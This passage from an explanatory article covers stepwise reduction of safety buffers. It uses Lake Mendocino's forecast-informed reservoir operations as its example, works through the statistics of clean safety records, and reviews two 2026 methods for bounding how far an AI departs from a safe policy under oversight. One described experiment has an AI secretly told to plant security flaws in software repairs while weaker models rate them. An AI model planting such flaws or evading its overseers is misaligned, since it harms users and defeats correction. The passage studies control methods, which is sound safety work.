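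The second step can reveal problems that the first cannot, such as a pump that struggles to restart after two hours off. The fifth step is easy to leave out, and Spain's reinforced operation has no published trigger of this kind.

### Flood space and stored water in California

Forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO) are a well-documented example of reducing a buffer in steps. People run the reservoirs with conventional software, so the example is evidence about the order of those steps but not about AI control.

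Many Californian reservoirs have to both prevent floods and store water for the dry season. The buffer against floods is empty space, so storing more water makes it smaller. Lake Mendocino, north of San Francisco, holds up to 116,500 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 m³). From November to February, its old rules reserved the space above 68,400 acre-feet for floodwater. If a storm raised the lake above that level, operators had to release the excess, even if no other storm was coming. In a dry spring, rain might never replace that water.

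The conflict worsened as the lake received less water from the neighbouring Eel River. These transfers averaged about 150,000 acre-feet a year until 2006 and 65,000 afterwards, according to the Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee's *Water Year (WY) 2020 Deviation Request, Lake Mendocino* (2019).

The old rules ignored weather forecasts because forecasts were too unreliable for flood control when the US Army Corps of Engineers issued the manuals for most western dams (Western States Water Council, 2026). The Corps' regulations call for continuous examination of flood schedules (text published by FindLaw). Yet Lake Mendocino's schedule stayed the same for 66 years, according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025).

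Under FIRO, operators keep some of the water in the flood space while the forecast is dry and release it before a large storm. This works only if the forecast gives them enough time:

lead time needed = time to release the water + time for it to pass the towns downstream

Talbot and Yeates (2026), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, estimate that releasing the water takes two days and that the water takes another one to three days to pass Guerneville, a town that often floods. Operators therefore need a reliable forecast three to five days ahead. The water tank is much easier to restore. If the pumps supply 250 m³ an hour more than customers use, they can replace the missing 309 m³ in about 75 minutes.

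### How the Army Corps approves a deviation

A dam's water control manual specifies how much water operators may store on each day of the year, and they need approval from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers to depart from it. At Lake Mendocino, a committee of government agencies and researchers that included the Corps itself requested this approval.

The Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee's evidence included a daily simulation that ran from December 2016 to June 2017. The local water agency used its decision software to calculate what it would have released, while operators followed the old manual. The simulated lake had lower peaks than the real one at the height of the flood season and ended the test with about 5,000 acre-feet more water. The committee acknowledges that the test covered a single, very wet season.

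The committee then applied to use the extra space one year at a time. Coleman (2019), in *The Corps approves major deviation for Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations effort*, reports that the Corps' South Pacific Division approved the deviation. It let operators store up to 80,050 acre-feet in winter, 11,650 more than before. The increase took up about a quarter of the flood space.

The second-year request listed a storage limit for every day, described the first year's results, and included an environmental assessment. The applicants had also consulted the federal fisheries agency about endangered species. The software could only recommend releases, and the Corps' operators kept full control.

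The second request also covered releasing water from the ordinary supply before a storm. If the storm then missed the lake, the region would have lost that water for nothing, so the local water agency had to agree to each release.

Each approval lasted one year, so the old limit would have returned if nobody had renewed the extra storage. The committee and the Corps' operators met after the first year to review the results before deciding what to request next.

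A permanent change took much longer. Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues (2020) stated in *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* that their study did not address all of the Corps' requirements for a new manual. Further deviations followed, and the Corps published a draft environmental assessment for public comment in July 2025, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)*, a page from RRFC, a local water district. The Corps approved the revised manual on 8 October 2025.

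The new manual leaves the legal boundary between flood space and stored water unchanged, but gives the Corps' water manager discretion over the 11,650 acre-feet above it. The manager can restore the full buffer whenever the forecast looks doubtful, without requesting another rule change.

### What the trials gained

| Period | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2018–19 | Fairly wet | Operators held water between storms and released it before the next one; no extra flow above the nuisance flood level downstream, and no water lost by the end of the season |
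| Year to September 2020 | Third driest in 127 years | 19 percent more water in storage, or over 11,000 acre-feet |
| Year to September 2025 | Several storms | Operators emptied the extra space five times on the basis of forecasts |
| April 2026 | Less rain than in 2025 | 84,000 acre-feet in storage, compared with an estimated level below 68,000 under the old rules |

The April 2026 figures come from The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026). The estimated gain exceeds the 11,650 acre-feet of extra storage that the manual allows, so the added space alone may not explain it. Like the other gains, it depends on a calculation of what would have happened under the old rules. The agencies that run the programme made most of these comparisons.

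Talbot and Yeates estimate that the extra water at FIRO's pilot sites since 2020 is worth $124.8 million, compared with $93.4 million spent on research. Their total leaves out any change in flood risk, which is the main possible drawback of a smaller buffer. An earlier economic assessment estimated benefits of $9.4 million a year at Lake Mendocino, with gains for everything it examined except hydropower, according to PreventionWeb's *New report confirms benefits of forecast-informed reservoir operations at Lake Mendocino*. At nearby Lake Sonoma, smaller temporary deviations have increased storage by 8 percent since 2023. Sonoma Water, the local agency, hopes to update that reservoir's manual by 2030.

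The results may not transfer to other regions. Forecasts of heavy rain are most accurate in the western United States, where most of it comes from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that meteorologists can track across the Pacific. They are less accurate in the central and southeastern states. Similarly, a small buffer that works for a town with steady demand may be too small for a utility whose demand varies more.

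The smaller buffer also depends on continued funding for forecasts. In the 2026 season, research aircraft made 68 flights to collect data on approaching storms. If these flights stopped and forecasts got worse, the Corps would have good reason to use less of the extra space.

Talbot and Yeates don't list AI among their forecasting improvements, and the revised manual relies on the National Weather Service's five-day streamflow forecasts. If the Corps wanted to use an AI weather forecast, it could start by running the new forecast alongside the old one for several winters, as it did with FIRO.

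The coming winter could be a harder test. The California Department of Water Resources' *As New Water Year Begins, California Prepares for Strong El Niño* (2026) warns of heavy storms and flooding. The most dangerous case for Lake Mendocino would be a large storm that forecasters missed until a day or two before it arrived, while the lake was already holding the extra water.

### Why a clean record proves so little

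Even if no winter from 2019 to 2026 brought a flood that the old rules would have prevented, that would be weak evidence that the extra storage is safe. If each of those eight winters were an independent trial, the annual chance of such a flood could still be as high as 31 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

To find this upper bound, let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

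(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 days without a breach, the bound is therefore 0.3 percent a day, three times the water utility's target of 0.1 percent. Several different rates could easily produce the same clean record:

| True daily chance of a breach | Chance of 1,000 days without one |
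|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 14% |
| 0.3% | 5% |

The utility would need about 3,000 days without a breach, or just over eight years, to establish that breaches occur on no more than 0.1 percent of days. One breach in that time would raise the total to about 4,740 days, or 13 years.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on treating every day as an independent test of the buffer. If the tank reached its buffered limit on only 200 of the 1,000 days, the other 800 provide little evidence, and the bound for a day that does test the buffer is 1.5 percent. Conditions also tend to be similar from one day to the next. In the extreme case where each week is either entirely safe or entirely dangerous, 1,000 days amount to only 143 trials, and the bound rises to 2.1 percent.

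The Corps had better evidence than a few winters without a disaster. Researchers had used past forecasts to simulate how the new rule would have handled storms that came before the trials. They could also measure how far each forecast was from the actual flow, which is informative even when nothing goes wrong.

The same approach makes the tank's automatic trigger practical. If the new demand forecast is no better than the old one, a trigger that fires only after a breach has a 36 percent chance of firing within 90 nights. A trigger based on the standard deviation of the errors has an 86 percent chance, if the errors are independent and normally distributed. It would restore the full buffer unnecessarily about 9 percent of the time, but that costs only €15 a day. With 180 nights of data, it would fire correctly 94 percent of the time and unnecessarily 3 percent of the time.

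Because the standard deviation mostly reflects ordinary errors, the utility should also restore the buffer after any single error above, say, 1,500 m³, and keep it in place until engineers find the cause.

### Limiting how far the AI departs from a safe policy

Two statistical methods from 2026 try to replace judgement about how much to loosen with a calculation. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, combine a safe policy with an optimised one that nobody has tested. A policy here gives the probability of each action in each situation. The combined policy makes the probability of each action proportional to

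min(optimised probability, *β* × safe probability)

The cap *β* determines how far the AI may depart from the safe policy. Suppose that the pumps can either start by nine or wait until eleven:

| Policy | Start by nine | Wait until eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 10% |
| Combined, *β* = 1 | 67% | 33% |
| Combined, *β* = 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Optimised | 20% | 80% |

The method chooses *β* using calibration data, which are records from the safe policy. It gives more weight to actions that the combined policy would take more often than the safe policy does, then estimates how often the combined policy would cause harm. It starts from the most cautious setting and raises *β*, stopping before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance. It also adds one imaginary bad result to the records, in case the next action goes wrong.

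For example, suppose one late start in ten led to a low-pressure warning, early starts led to none, and the utility tolerates warnings on 5 percent of evenings. Without the imaginary result, the AI could wait until eleven on half of all evenings. With it, the share falls to 46 percent if the utility has 1,000 evenings of records and to 26 percent if it has only 100, because the AI has to stay closer to the safe policy when there is less evidence.

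The guarantee is that the expected loss is at most

*α* + max(*α*, *B* − *α*) × *ε*

where *α* is the tolerance, *B* the largest possible loss, and *ε* a measure of how much *β* would change if one record were different. If *ε* is 0.01 and *B* is 1, a 5 percent tolerance becomes a limit of about 6 percent, which may be acceptable. But a tolerance of 0.1 percent becomes 1.1 percent, eleven times the target.

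The imaginary result causes a similar problem for rare risks. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, the utility would need nearly 5,000 evenings (almost 14 years) of records without a breach before the AI could wait until eleven on half of all evenings.

The method assumes that the safe policy is safe, that conditions stay the same, and that the software can calculate how likely each policy is to take each action. Its guarantee holds only on average across situations, so the AI could do well on most evenings and badly in every storm. The proof also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues use approximations in practice.

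The method also requires that the safe policy sometimes take the actions that the AI would take. The utility's old rule always starts the pumps at the same level, so its records contain no data on starting them later, and the method would never allow a later start. The small, reversible actions in the second step of the sequence could supply the missing data.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on choosing training data for statistical models and on designing sequences that imitate biological molecules. In the first test, it kept violations at the target of 20 percent while the models' predictions improved. In the second, more than 80 percent of the sequences soon became unusable without the method. Moderate control, which meant tolerating failure in more than 60 percent of cases, slightly improved the results, probably because the software wasted fewer attempts. Neither test showed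 reliability close to what a town expects of its water supply.

### Adjusting a penalty after each outcome

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the AI's caution while it operates. They need a baseline action that causes no harm, such as starting the pumps by nine, and one or more overseers, which can be simple programs or weaker AI models. Each overseer rates the baseline and every alternative. The AI then picks the action with the highest score:

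score = usefulness − *λ* × total difference between the action's ratings and the baseline's

When *λ* is zero, the AI ignores the overseers. When it is large enough, the AI always chooses the baseline. After each action, the software updates the penalty:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (loss − *α*)

*α* is the target rate of harm and *η* is the size of the adjustment. With a 5 percent target and *η* = 0.1, a low-pressure warning raises *λ* by 0.095 and each quiet evening lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 quiet evenings to cancel the effect of one warning.

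After *T* actions, the average loss is at most

*α* + ((*λ*ₛ − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1)/*T*

where *λ*₀ is the starting penalty and *λ*ₛ the penalty at which the AI always chooses the baseline. If these are 0 and 0.5, the second term is 6/*T*. With a target of 5 percent, the limit is 11 percent after 100 evenings and 5.6 percent after 1,000. But with a target of 0.1 percent, the guarantee would still permit seven breaches in the first 1,000 evenings.

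Unlike the guarantee from conformal policy control, this one holds even if conditions change or somebody deliberately chooses difficult cases. But it requires the overseers to rate every alternative differently from the baseline, and the software to receive data on each loss. It also assumes that the baseline never causes harm, which isn't quite true of the tank, because a main can burst just after the pumps start.

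In one experiment, an AI played a text-based adventure game in which some choices broke ethical rules. These are averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The method kept violations fairly close to the target, and the loosest target gave up none of the reward.

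A second experiment used 300 software repairs. An AI wrote three versions of each, and on about half of the tasks it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough version. A weaker model rated each version ten times. With a 5 percent target, the system chose a flawed repair on exactly 5.0 percent of tasks, but it solved only 14.3 percent. It solved 29.0 percent without the penalty and 12.0 percent with the baseline alone.

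A much simpler method would have done nearly as well. Choosing the thorough version at random on 9 percent of tasks, and the baseline on the rest, would also have produced about 5 percent flawed repairs and solved about 13.5 percent of the tasks. The overseers' ratings added less than one percentage point to the share of tasks solved. The rating-based method had a clearer advantage when flawed versions suddenly became four times as common. Its rate of flawed repairs stayed within about two percentage points of the target, while the rate for a voting system with an adjustable threshold went well above it.

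The drawback of this adaptation for a water utility is that the penalty keeps falling as long as nothing goes wrong, so a long quiet period makes the AI act less cautiously even if the risk hasn't changed. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. A utility could use it to limit minor events, such as low-pressure warnings, as long as a separate safety filter enforces the buffered limit whatever the value of *λ*.
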